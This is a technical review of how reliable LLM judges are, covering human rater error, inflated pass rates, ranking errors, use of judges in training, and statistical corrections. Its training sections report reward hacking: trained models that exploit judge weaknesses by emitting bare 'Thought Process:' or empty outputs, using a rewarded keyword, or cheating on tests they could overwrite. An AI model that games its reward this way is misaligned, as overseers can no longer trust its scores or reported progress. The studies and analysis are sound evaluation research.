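Human raters make plain mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), 15 people scored answers to Korean questions from 1 to 5, with two people per answer. They had a reference answer and a rubric, and had to justify every score. The two scores were within one point of each other for 84% of answers, but more than two points apart for 8.4%.

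Many of these large differences seemed to come from inattention. Some raters gave several answers the same score after barely looking at them. Others spent more than 1,000 seconds on one answer, when the average was about 150, which suggests that they had lost concentration. The researchers excluded these cases from their tests of LLM judges. If they had kept them, some of the raters' errors would have been counted as errors by the judges.

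Raters can also miss errors even when they are paying attention. In another part of the study, an annotator inserted false information into 88 good answers, and three reviewers checked whether the altered passages were true. The researchers discarded 34 of the answers because the reviewers couldn't identify the error. Some of the alterations may have been too minor or obscure to count as errors, but raters who read whole answers at normal speed would presumably miss more.

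The judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much worse. When they scored the other 54 answers, each identified the false information in only nine. The comparison favours the reviewers, because they knew which passage to check and the 54 answers were the ones whose errors all three reviewers had confirmed. Both judges are also old by now. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge will catch whatever people miss.

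People can be inconsistent too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a preference between two answers changed when the answers swapped places. On complex tasks, human preferences changed in about 33% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. In the harder of the study's two sets, all the answers to a question came from the same model, so many pairs were close in quality. People took more than ten minutes on average to compare each pair in that set.

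Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings may not be a reliable gold standard. That's fair for near-ties, but it doesn't make the judges a better standard, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong, as Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B was.

### Finding out who was right

Fatigue doesn't affect an LLM judge, so it could plausibly catch errors that careless or poorly qualified raters miss. But a disagreement alone doesn't show that the judge has caught such an error. Someone has to re-examine the disputed responses, ideally an expert who doesn't know which scores came from the judge.

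One such check favoured the judge more often than the human. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite their sources. Human assessors and GPT-4o had labelled whether each cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Another person then labelled a random sample of their disagreements from scratch. The new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31%. A label picked at random from the three would match the assessor's a third of the time, so the original assessors did no better than chance on these disputed sentences.

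Both the original assessors and GPT-4o made errors, and in nearly a fifth of cases the new assessor's label matched neither of theirs. The original assessors had labelled 47% of the sentences "no support", while the new assessor labelled 50% of them "full support". So some of GPT-4o's apparent overrating was probably strictness by the original assessors. But there was only one new assessor, who may have been unusually lenient.

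In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) also used blinded human adjudicators when they compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns a label and its probabilities without written reasoning. On 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the better judge of hard questions with right and wrong answers. Because both judges were LLMs, the result doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra is right when a human rater disagrees with it.

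Blinding matters because a judge's explanation can be persuasive but false. When Son and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an altered answer next to the original, the judges found the real error in 26 and 32 of the 54 pairs, respectively, and invented a reason for preferring one answer in another 13 and 16. An adjudicator who reads such a reason before forming an opinion may accept it.

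*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) did not take this precaution. Two of its authors re-examined disputed labels for hallucinations (statements that a source doesn't support). They could see the original label and the reasons two LLMs had given. If they couldn't agree, a majority vote decided among five labels: the original one, one from each LLM and one from each author. If both LLMs reject the original label and the authors are split, the LLMs win three to two, although their labels are the ones in question. Corrections reached this way are weak evidence that the LLMs were right.

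Even a blind review, if it covers only the disputed cases, can raise the judge's apparent accuracy but not lower it, because it never re-examines the labels on which the judge and the human raters agreed. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 responses, and a review finds that the judge was right in 10 of the 20 disputes. The judge's apparent accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But if the judge and the raters were both wrong about 10 of the 80 responses they agreed on, perhaps because they accepted the same fluent but false answers, the judge's real accuracy is still 80%. To find such shared errors, reviewers also need to re-examine a random sample of the responses on which the judge and the raters agreed.

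Adjudication works best when the disagreement is about a fact, such as whether a passage supports a sentence. On the Thai exam answer that scored 1, 7 and 8, everyone agreed on what the student had left out. A fourth examiner could add another opinion, but only a clearer grading rule could settle how many points to deduct for the omission.

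## What conclusions go wrong when judges accept poor responses?

A judge that accepts most poor responses makes nearly every system look good and hides much of the difference between strong and weak ones. The harm depends on how people use the scores. The scores can still rank systems correctly when the judge's errors make pass rates almost meaningless, but a model trained on those scores may learn to produce the poor responses that the judge accepts.

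### The pass rate a judge reports

Let θ be the share of a system's responses that the human reference accepts. The judge accepts some of those good responses and some of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is on average

reported rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, about what most judges managed on feedback for student programs.

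| True pass rate | Reported pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | +75.0 |
| 20% | 79.2% | +59.2 |
| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 |
| 80% | 91.8% | +11.8 |
| 93% | 94.5% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 |

The error is the share of responses wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. It is zero when the true pass rate is

θ* = (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)]

The judge's reported pass rate is too high when the true rate is below θ* and too low when it is above. For the judge in the table, θ* is 0.75/0.79, or about 95%, so it overstates the pass rate of any system whose true rate is lower than that. GPT-4o's labels for answers on fire-safety law had a θ* of only about 18%, because it rejected nearly all the bad answers and many good ones. It therefore understated a true pass rate of 72%.

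Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its errors cancel out when the true accuracy is 75% (θ*). They warn that some of the progress reported in published research may come from such judge errors, since different judges bias results in different directions and by different amounts.

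The formula also shows what happens to the gap between two systems. If the judge has the same error rates for both,

reported gap = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets, here 0.21, is Youden's J, which Collot and colleagues use to choose between judges. If one system is right 93% of the time and another 50%, the judge's scores shrink the 43-point gap between them to 9 points. The judge overstates the weaker system's accuracy by 35.5 points and the stronger system's by 1.5.

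A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. With perfect labels, we would need about 350 responses from each system to detect a true difference between 70% and 60% in four tests out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. With this judge, the difference shrinks to 2.1 points and we would need about 3,600. Judge calls are cheap, so the larger sample may be affordable, but a team that keeps its old sample size will often conclude that a real improvement made no difference.

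### When rankings survive

If a judge's error rates are the same for every system and J is above zero, its expected pass rates rank the systems correctly, however lenient it is. If the error rates differ between systems, the ranking can be wrong.

Judges often accept wrong answers from stronger models because those models make more convincing mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. When Qwen2.5-72B judged wrong maths solutions, it rejected 68% of those by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the difference isn't only due to which problems each model failed. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then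 reasoned consistently from it.

If Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B were both right 60% of the time and the judge accepted 95% of their correct solutions, their reported pass rates would be about 70% and 90%, respectively, a 20-point gap between two equally accurate models.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates this effect from the ordinary shrinking of the gap. For an old and a new version of a system,

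reported change = J_old × true change + [ΔTPR × θ_new + ΔFPR × (1 − θ_new)]

where FPR is 1 − TNR, the share of bad responses accepted, and Δ means the new version's rate minus the old one's. The order reverses if the part in square brackets has the opposite sign to the first part and is larger. For example, let the old version be right 70% of the time and the new one 65%, with a TPR of 0.96 for both. If the judge rejects 40% of the old version's failures and only 20% of the new one's, it reports 85.2% for the old version and 90.4% for the new one. The upgrade made the system worse, and the judge reports a gain of 5 points.

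Li collected 35 public submissions from mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model fix software, on 250 real coding issues. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were shown each issue and proposed fix and judged whether the fix resolved the issue. Li compared their judgments with the results of the project's own tests instead of human ratings. For the typical submission, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed fixes and the other two judges accepted about 66%. Across submissions, the rate ranged from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

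All three judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger submissions, even among fixes for the same issue. The acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of submissions than for the worse half. The true difference may be smaller, because some of those fixes may have been correct but failed a faulty test, and this could happen more often with stronger submissions.

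This partly offsets the advantage that constant error rates give to weak systems. The judges ranked the 35 submissions broadly correctly, and their rankings correlated with the test results at 0.71 to 0.79 (Kendall's τ). But they were overconfident on 20 planned comparisons between one version and the next. In eight of the 60 verdicts, the judges found an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in three they missed one that the tests had found. After a change to the set-up and reasoning effort of one system based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's judgments showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

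Reversals are harder to demonstrate. The judge and the tests disagreed on which way the difference went in 11 of the 60 comparisons, but simulated judges with no bias towards any system disagreed with the tests about as often, because many of the true differences were tiny. The judge never reported a statistically significant improvement where the tests showed a significant decline. Li did find one clear reversal elsewhere, on customer-service tasks, where one of four judges reversed a nine-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on whether the task succeeded.

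Close comparisons also caused most of the errors in *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), which covers 25 customer-service agents built on 14 models. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the agents closely matched their ranking by actual task success, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, it favoured the worse one less than 1% of the time. When the gap was smaller, it favoured the worse one 31% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 39% of the time. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8's 31% runs from about 12% to 50%, and part of the disagreement must come from chance in measuring success. These errors still matter because a company choosing between two versions of its own product is usually making a close comparison.

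When two systems score close together, the choice of judge can also change which one ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that Claude ranks first of four web agents under expert labels, while GPT-4o ranks first under labels from GPT-4o-mini. In Li's analysis of the same data, the two agents are only 1.7 points apart under the expert labels.

Sunkavalli ranked judges by how well their essay scores agreed with human scores, then corrected for each judge's severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but none of the changes was larger than chance would produce. The test could detect only large changes, of more than about 0.11 in weighted kappa. Because it compared rankings of judges, it doesn't show whether a severe or lenient judge ranks the essays, or the systems it evaluates, in the right order.

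### Pass marks

Inflated scores directly affect decisions based on a pass mark, because those decisions depend on the score's absolute value. If a company released any system with a reported pass rate of at least 90%, the judge in the first table would let through a system that is right only 71% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, a system that is right 24% of the time would qualify. With a threshold of 97%, even a perfect system would fail, because the judge accepts only 96% of good responses.

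The same problem arises when a judge decides whether each response passes. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten required points. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so the average answer scored about half a point too high. With a pass mark of six, the judge made the right decision for 90% of the 180 answers. Since it almost never rejected a point that was present, nearly all of the 18 or so wrong decisions must have been to pass answers that should have failed. Zhu constructed the answers with known contents, so errors in human labels can't explain these mistakes.

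Inflating scores by an average of half a point is enough to affect a tenth of the decisions, because many answers score just below the pass mark. The same inflation would affect few decisions if most answers scored 2 or 9.

Severe judges cause the opposite error. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human reference passed them, and wrongly passed only 1%. On one set of English essays, individual judges wrongly failed from 11% to 86% of all essays, measured against a second trained rater's scores. The first human rater's scores would have wrongly failed 4%.

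A judge's passing score can also be useful and still let through many failures. In *GAUGE*, 40% of the customer-service conversations failed the customer's task, as did 20% of those that the judges' scores marked as satisfactory. Human satisfaction ratings would not have been a better test. In a separate sample, 57.5% of the conversations that human raters found satisfactory had failed, almost exactly the failure rate for the whole sample. A judge tuned to match those ratings would agree closely with people while accepting failed conversations.

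### Choosing the best of several responses

Many systems generate several responses to the same prompt and use a judge to choose one, a method called best-of-N selection. Leniency alone does no harm here, because it doesn't change which response ranks first. But the judge needs to tell the responses to one prompt apart, and a correlation over a whole dataset is a poor measure of that ability.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg measured the benefit as

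recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

averaged over prompts, so 0% is no better than picking at random and 100% is perfect. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, while a random pick would succeed about 25% of the time.

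Most of the correlation arose because some prompts led to good responses from every model and others to poor ones, and the judge's scores followed that pattern. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same high score, the choice among them is random, and the chosen response has an average quality of 0.74.

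When GPT-5 compared responses directly instead of scoring them separately, ties almost disappeared, and recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. The overall figure was higher because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. Landesberg also did not check the dataset's reference scores against new human ratings. Both methods used the same pairs and reference scores, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage.

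Selection can also make inflation worse. When a judge picks the highest-scoring of many responses, it tends to pick one it has overrated, and more candidates give it more chances to do so. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides an example from programming problems, with 16 candidate programs per problem and unit tests as the reference. Without further training of any model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B approved of the programs they selected far more often than those programs worked. Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many when a single word made the prompt more lenient.

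### Filtering training data

Developers also use judges to remove bad examples before training a model. The judge in the first table would remove 25% of the bad examples and 4% of the good ones. If half of the examples were bad to begin with, 44% of those remaining would still be bad.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filtering step on maths problems by sampling 64 solutions from each model and keeping those that GPT-4o accepted. On fairly easy problems, filtering helped the weaker models a lot. Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. The strongest models gained much less, because GPT-4o missed more of their errors.

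Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered solutions, so the effect on training is an inference. If it holds, filtering would help least with examples from strong models, which developers often prefer as training data. The bad examples that pass the filter would also be the more convincing ones, and a model trained on them might learn to make mistakes that the same judge can't detect.

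A small share of bad training examples can lead a model to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with faulty automatic checkers. In one of them, six models learned from examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating on programming tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of further training, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true success instead of the faulty measure prevented this. The faulty measure was a set of tests that the model could overwrite, so the experiment supports careful filtering in general but doesn't show how well an LLM judge would filter examples.

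### Training on judge scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge or another checker rewards those it accepts, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. Common methods compare each reward with the average for the same prompt, so a judge that is equally likely to accept any bad response does limited damage. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, it rewards 96% of good responses and 75% of bad ones, so training still favors good responses.

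For this case, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts mathematically that errors mainly slow learning if J is above zero, that the model learns nothing if J is zero, and that it gets worse if J is below zero. Training on programming problems with artificial errors reproduced the predicted boundary at zero, and results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also fit the prediction. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions had been reversed. It reached 76% with correct rewards.

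Real judges, however, repeatedly accept the same kinds of bad response, and a model can learn them during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than the error rate. In one controlled test, a checker rewarded wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker ended with a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker rewarded such answers only half the time, the model did not learn to use the word.

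Models trained against LLM judges have learned to exploit such weaknesses on their own. One judge tended to accept responses that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:" with no answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The judges' scores rose, but any person would have rejected these outputs, so human scores would have fallen to zero.

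The damage can also be gradual. In a medical experiment, a weak judge decided whether responses met a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These cut-offs come from particular tasks, and Gupta and Joshi call accuracy only a coarse guide, since some checkers that looked robust beforehand still failed during training.

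Training doesn't always collapse, even when the same wrong responses earn a reward every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, once with a weak set of tests that accepted some wrong programs and once with a much more thorough set. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. On new problems, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow. About half of those programs were truly wrong, and most of the rest were counted as wrong only because the two sets of tests disagreed.

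Zhang's result comes from 400 training steps on very small models, with rewards from tests instead of an LLM judge. A model can also gain less from a wrong program that happens to pass three tests than from a phrase that works on every question. Even so, anyone watching only the training reward would have overestimated how much the model was improving.

A judge can steer a system without changing the model, because some agents repeatedly edit their own prompts or code and keep the changes that a judge approves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one such judge that gave a software package 4 out of 5, while a human reviewer gave it 2. In another case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as "defensive". A system that keeps whatever scores well would have kept that code and might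 have written more like it.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent edited a web page to turn more visitors into customers. When the agent assessed its own edits, it accepted every one that made the page worse. A stricter judge accepted 40% of the harmful edits but also rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. It could assess how long and cluttered the page was, but it had no data on how much either affected customers, and a stricter prompt cannot supply that data.

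### Rare but dangerous responses

Safety tests often look for something that happens once in hundreds or thousands of responses, such as instructions for making a weapon. A judge can greatly overstate how often this happens by flagging harmless responses, while still missing some of the harmful ones, which is the more serious error.

In Collot and colleagues' safety example, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge flagged 196 responses and missed 20 violations, and the other flagged 116 and missed 36. Both would overstate the violation rate, at 19.6% and 11.6% instead of 8.3%, because false alarms among the many safe responses outnumbered the missed violations. Anyone who chose the judge with the more accurate rate would get the one that missed nearly twice as many violations.

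The problem grows as violations become rarer. Suppose a system produces 10 dangerous responses in 10,000, and the judge again accepts 96% of good responses and rejects 25% of bad ones. On average, it flags about 402 responses, including 2 or 3 of the dangerous ones, and passes the other 7 or 8 dangerous ones. If an update doubles the number of dangerous responses to 20, the judge flags about 404, so the reported violation rate rises from 4.02% to 4.04%, which is too small a change to notice.

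This calculation uses borrowed error rates. A judge built to detect dangerous content may reject far more than 25% of it, and no experiment described above follows a missed violation through to a decision to release a system. But the problem doesn't depend on the judge being that poor. A judge that caught 90% of dangerous responses and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones would flag about 109 responses before the update and 118 after it. Random variation in the number of false alarms would be about as large as that difference, so the overall rate would be a poor warning that the danger had doubled. Reading the flagged responses would reveal the increase, since 18 of them would be dangerous instead of 9.

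## How can human ratings be used to check and correct a judge?

If people rate some of the responses that a judge has scored, called the calibration set, we can estimate how often the judge accepts bad responses and rejects good ones. We can use those two error rates to correct the pass rate the judge reports for the other responses. The correction estimates what share of the responses is good, but it doesn't show which of the accepted ones are bad. It also only recovers the pass rate that these human raters would have given, including any mistakes they share.

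### Which responses should people rate?

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it may contain too few bad responses. In the test of feedback on student programs by Jain and colleagues, about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a random sample of 200 would include about 15 invalid ones. If the judge rejected a quarter of them, its true negative rate (TNR) could plausibly be from about 3% to 47%. With 100 invalid items, the margin of error would shrink to 8 or 9 points either way, but people would have to rate about 1,300 random items to find that many.

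A quicker way to find bad responses is to oversample those that the judge rejected, but this distorts the measured error rates unless the sample is weighted. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are good, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 96% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 25%. It accepts 855 responses and rejects 145. If people rate 100 from each group, they will find about 70 good responses, of which the judge accepted 56, and 130 bad ones, of which it rejected 86. The unweighted sample therefore gives a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 66%. To recover the true rates, each accepted response in the sample has to count 8.55 times and each rejected one 1.45 times.

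Bad responses from a weaker model are also easy to collect, but the judge may reject them more often than it rejects bad responses from the system it is supposed to evaluate.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other LLMs to choose which responses people should rate. These LLMs score all the responses. The method then draws 20 random subsets and gives people the one in which the judge's correlation with the other LLMs is closest to its correlation with them over the full set. This needed 32.5% fewer human ratings than random selection to estimate the judge's correlation with people equally accurately. However, the method was designed for correlations and similar coefficients, so it doesn't ensure that the sample has enough bad responses to measure the TNR.

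Raters should not see the judge's score or explanation, because the explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. In the German law exam study by Nagl and colleagues, the writer of each exam task also graded the solutions, but the researchers excluded those grades when measuring agreement because the writer knew the intended solution.

### Correcting the pass rate

The reported pass rate depends on the true rate, the TPR and the TNR. Solving that relationship for the true rate gives

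true rate = (reported rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in an ICML 2026 paper.

The judge described earlier has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. If it passes 85.5% of responses, the corrected pass rate is (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.105/0.21, or 50%.

Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the reported rate by almost five. If chance raises the reported rate by two points, to 87.5%, the corrected rate rises to 59.5%. An error in the TNR also distorts the result. If the TNR is really 0.30 and the true rate is 50%, the judge will report 83%, and a correction that assumes a TNR of 0.25 will turn this into 38%. A reported rate below 75% would give a negative result, a sign that chance or a wrong error rate has affected the numbers.

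### How many human labels does this take?

The uncertainty comes from the reported rate and from both error rates. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where p is the reported rate over n responses, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Judge calls are cheap, so n can be very large and the first term almost disappears. The number of human labels then sets the limit.

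Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 that passes 30% of responses. They estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 (10 percentage points) takes about 200 human labels, split equally between good and bad responses. However, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 with 100 labels of each kind, and getting below 0.1 takes nearly 200 of each. Even this is a favourable case, because the judge would pass 30% of responses if all of them were bad. The corrected pass rate is therefore zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the true pass rate were 50%, it would take about 640 labels in total to get below 0.1 with the same judge.

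An equal split isn't always best. To get the narrowest interval from a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR)]

after a small pilot with, for example, ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates. For the judge in their example, this means about four bad responses for each good one when the reported rate is 30%, and about five good ones for each bad one when it is 90%.

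The rule assumes that both the TPR and the TNR are close to 1, so it doesn't suit a very lenient judge. With a TPR of 0.96, a TNR of 0.25 and a true rate of 50%, it gives about 0.7 bad responses for each good one, but minimising the variance directly gives 2.2.

Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction brought the average error in the win rate closer to zero for all six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

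### Is the judge worth using at all?

People could also rate a random sample of responses without using the judge. At a true rate of 50%, about 384 human ratings give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge with equal true positive and true negative rates can do better than human ratings alone only if both rates are above about 85%.

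The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the share of responses that people rated as good, which is useful information when the calibration set is a random sample. Prediction-powered inference uses this share too, by taking the judge's pass rate for all responses and adding the average difference between the human and judge labels in the calibration set. Suppose the judge accepts 85.5% of all responses, and in the calibration set it accepts 85% while people accept 50%. The difference is 50 − 85, or −35 points, so the estimate is 85.5 − 35, or 50.5%.

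Another option, maximum likelihood, finds the pass rate, TPR and TNR that together best fit all the human and judge labels.

The table shows roughly how many human labels each method needs for a 95% interval of ±5 percentage points, assuming a true rate of 50%, a random calibration set and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | TPR 0.90, TNR 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 384 | 384 |
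| Rogan-Gladen | 3,940 | 216 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 413 | 154 |
| Maximum likelihood | 350 | 138 |

With the lenient judge, even the best method reduces the number of human ratings needed by only 9%, and Rogan-Gladen needs ten times as many ratings as using no judge. The more accurate judge reduces the number needed by up to 64%.

Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice when the calibration set has a different share of good responses from the responses under evaluation. This happens when a team adds extra bad responses or reuses an old calibration set. Suppose half of the calibration set is good, but the system's true pass rate is 80%. The lenient judge reports 91.8%, which Rogan-Gladen corrects to 80%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average difference between the judge's and human ratings in the calibration set, 35.5 points, and gives 56.3%. Weighting the calibration responses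 can fix this error if the team knows how likely each one was to be included, but teams often don't know this for an old set.

### What if the error rates change?

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the judge's TPR and TNR to be the same on the calibration set and the responses under evaluation. These rates can differ even with the same judge and prompt, because judges often miss more errors in responses from stronger models.

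In Zhou and colleagues' maths test, the judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose a team calibrates the judge on the weak model and applies the correction to the stronger one. If the TPR is 0.95 for both and the stronger model is right 60% of the time, the judge would accept about 90% of its solutions, and the correction would raise that estimate to 92%, slightly further from the true rate. A narrow interval around 92% wouldn't reveal the problem, because the interval only allows for chance.

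The best protection is to have people rate some responses from every system the team wants to compare. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. This should help when length affects the judge, but it requires enough good and bad responses in each group.

### When human labels are scarce

With few human labels, the estimated TPR and TNR can be far off, and the correction magnifies those errors. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore use the human labels to calculate a range that should contain each rate with 75% probability. They then find the maximum-likelihood estimate within those ranges, which narrow as people add labels.

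This method accepts a small bias in exchange for less random error. Shen and colleagues tested it on toxic comments and potentially unsafe chatbot responses, with judges that included Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more human labels, respectively, and were largest when labels were scarce.

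Grouping by confidence may help less with other judges. In the search test by Yu and colleagues, small models were about as confident when they accepted wrongly as when they accepted correctly.

If a team instead sets fixed limits for the error rates and gets them wrong, adding more labels won't remove the resulting bias. With enough labels, ordinary maximum likelihood is then more accurate. Shen and colleagues prove this for error rates fixed at a single value, but their theory doesn't cover the version they recommend, which uses the same labels to set the ranges and compute the estimate.

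### Adding more judges

A team might combine several judges in the hope of needing fewer human ratings. Jain and colleagues tried this with their 14 judges of feedback on student programs and measured the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback across the six systems with human labels.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
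| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto, repaired data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no systems with human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression, five systems with human labels | 1.2 |

About 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing, often because a judge hadn't copied the feedback correctly into its answer. A missing label effectively counted as a vote against the feedback, so the majority vote did badly until the researchers reduced the missing share to 3.5% by matching up more of the answers.

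The veto rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback (TPR) and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback (TNR), compared with a TNR of 19.2% for the majority vote. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were still close because the invalid items it accepted roughly balanced the valid ones it rejected. At those rates, the two errors cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid, and five of the six systems were within two points of that. For a system with only 50% valid feedback, the same veto would report about 82%. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

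In the regression, each system has its own true pass rate and each judge its own TPR and TNR. Fourteen systems and 14 judges give 196 reported pass rates and 42 unknowns. Jain and colleagues search for the values that best fit the reported rates while staying close to the known values from human labels. Without human labels, the regression's estimated pass rates are too high because the judges are lenient. With one labelled system, it did about as well as the best voting method, and with more labelled systems it did better.

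The 1.2 points overstate the regression's advantage over the veto. Labelling five systems leaves only one for the test, so the 1.2 points are an average over six tests with one system each, while the 2.8 points are the largest error across all six. Labelling five systems also took about 200 hours of human work. The regression assumes, as Rogan-Gladen does, that each judge has the same error rates for every system.

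### Why a bigger panel helps so little

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right only 71% of the time, and at 0.95 it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Judges with highly correlated errors mostly fail on the same items, so too few of them are right to outvote those that are wrong.

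*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations in this range. The study ran the same model several times, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult response pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but this model was a poor candidate for voting anyway because it was right less than half the time.

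Combining different models should help more, but the mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Jain and colleagues' panel included models from several companies, yet all 14 missed the same items, which made up about a quarter of the invalid feedback. No voting rule could catch these, even one that lets a single judge reject an item.

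### Correcting graded scores

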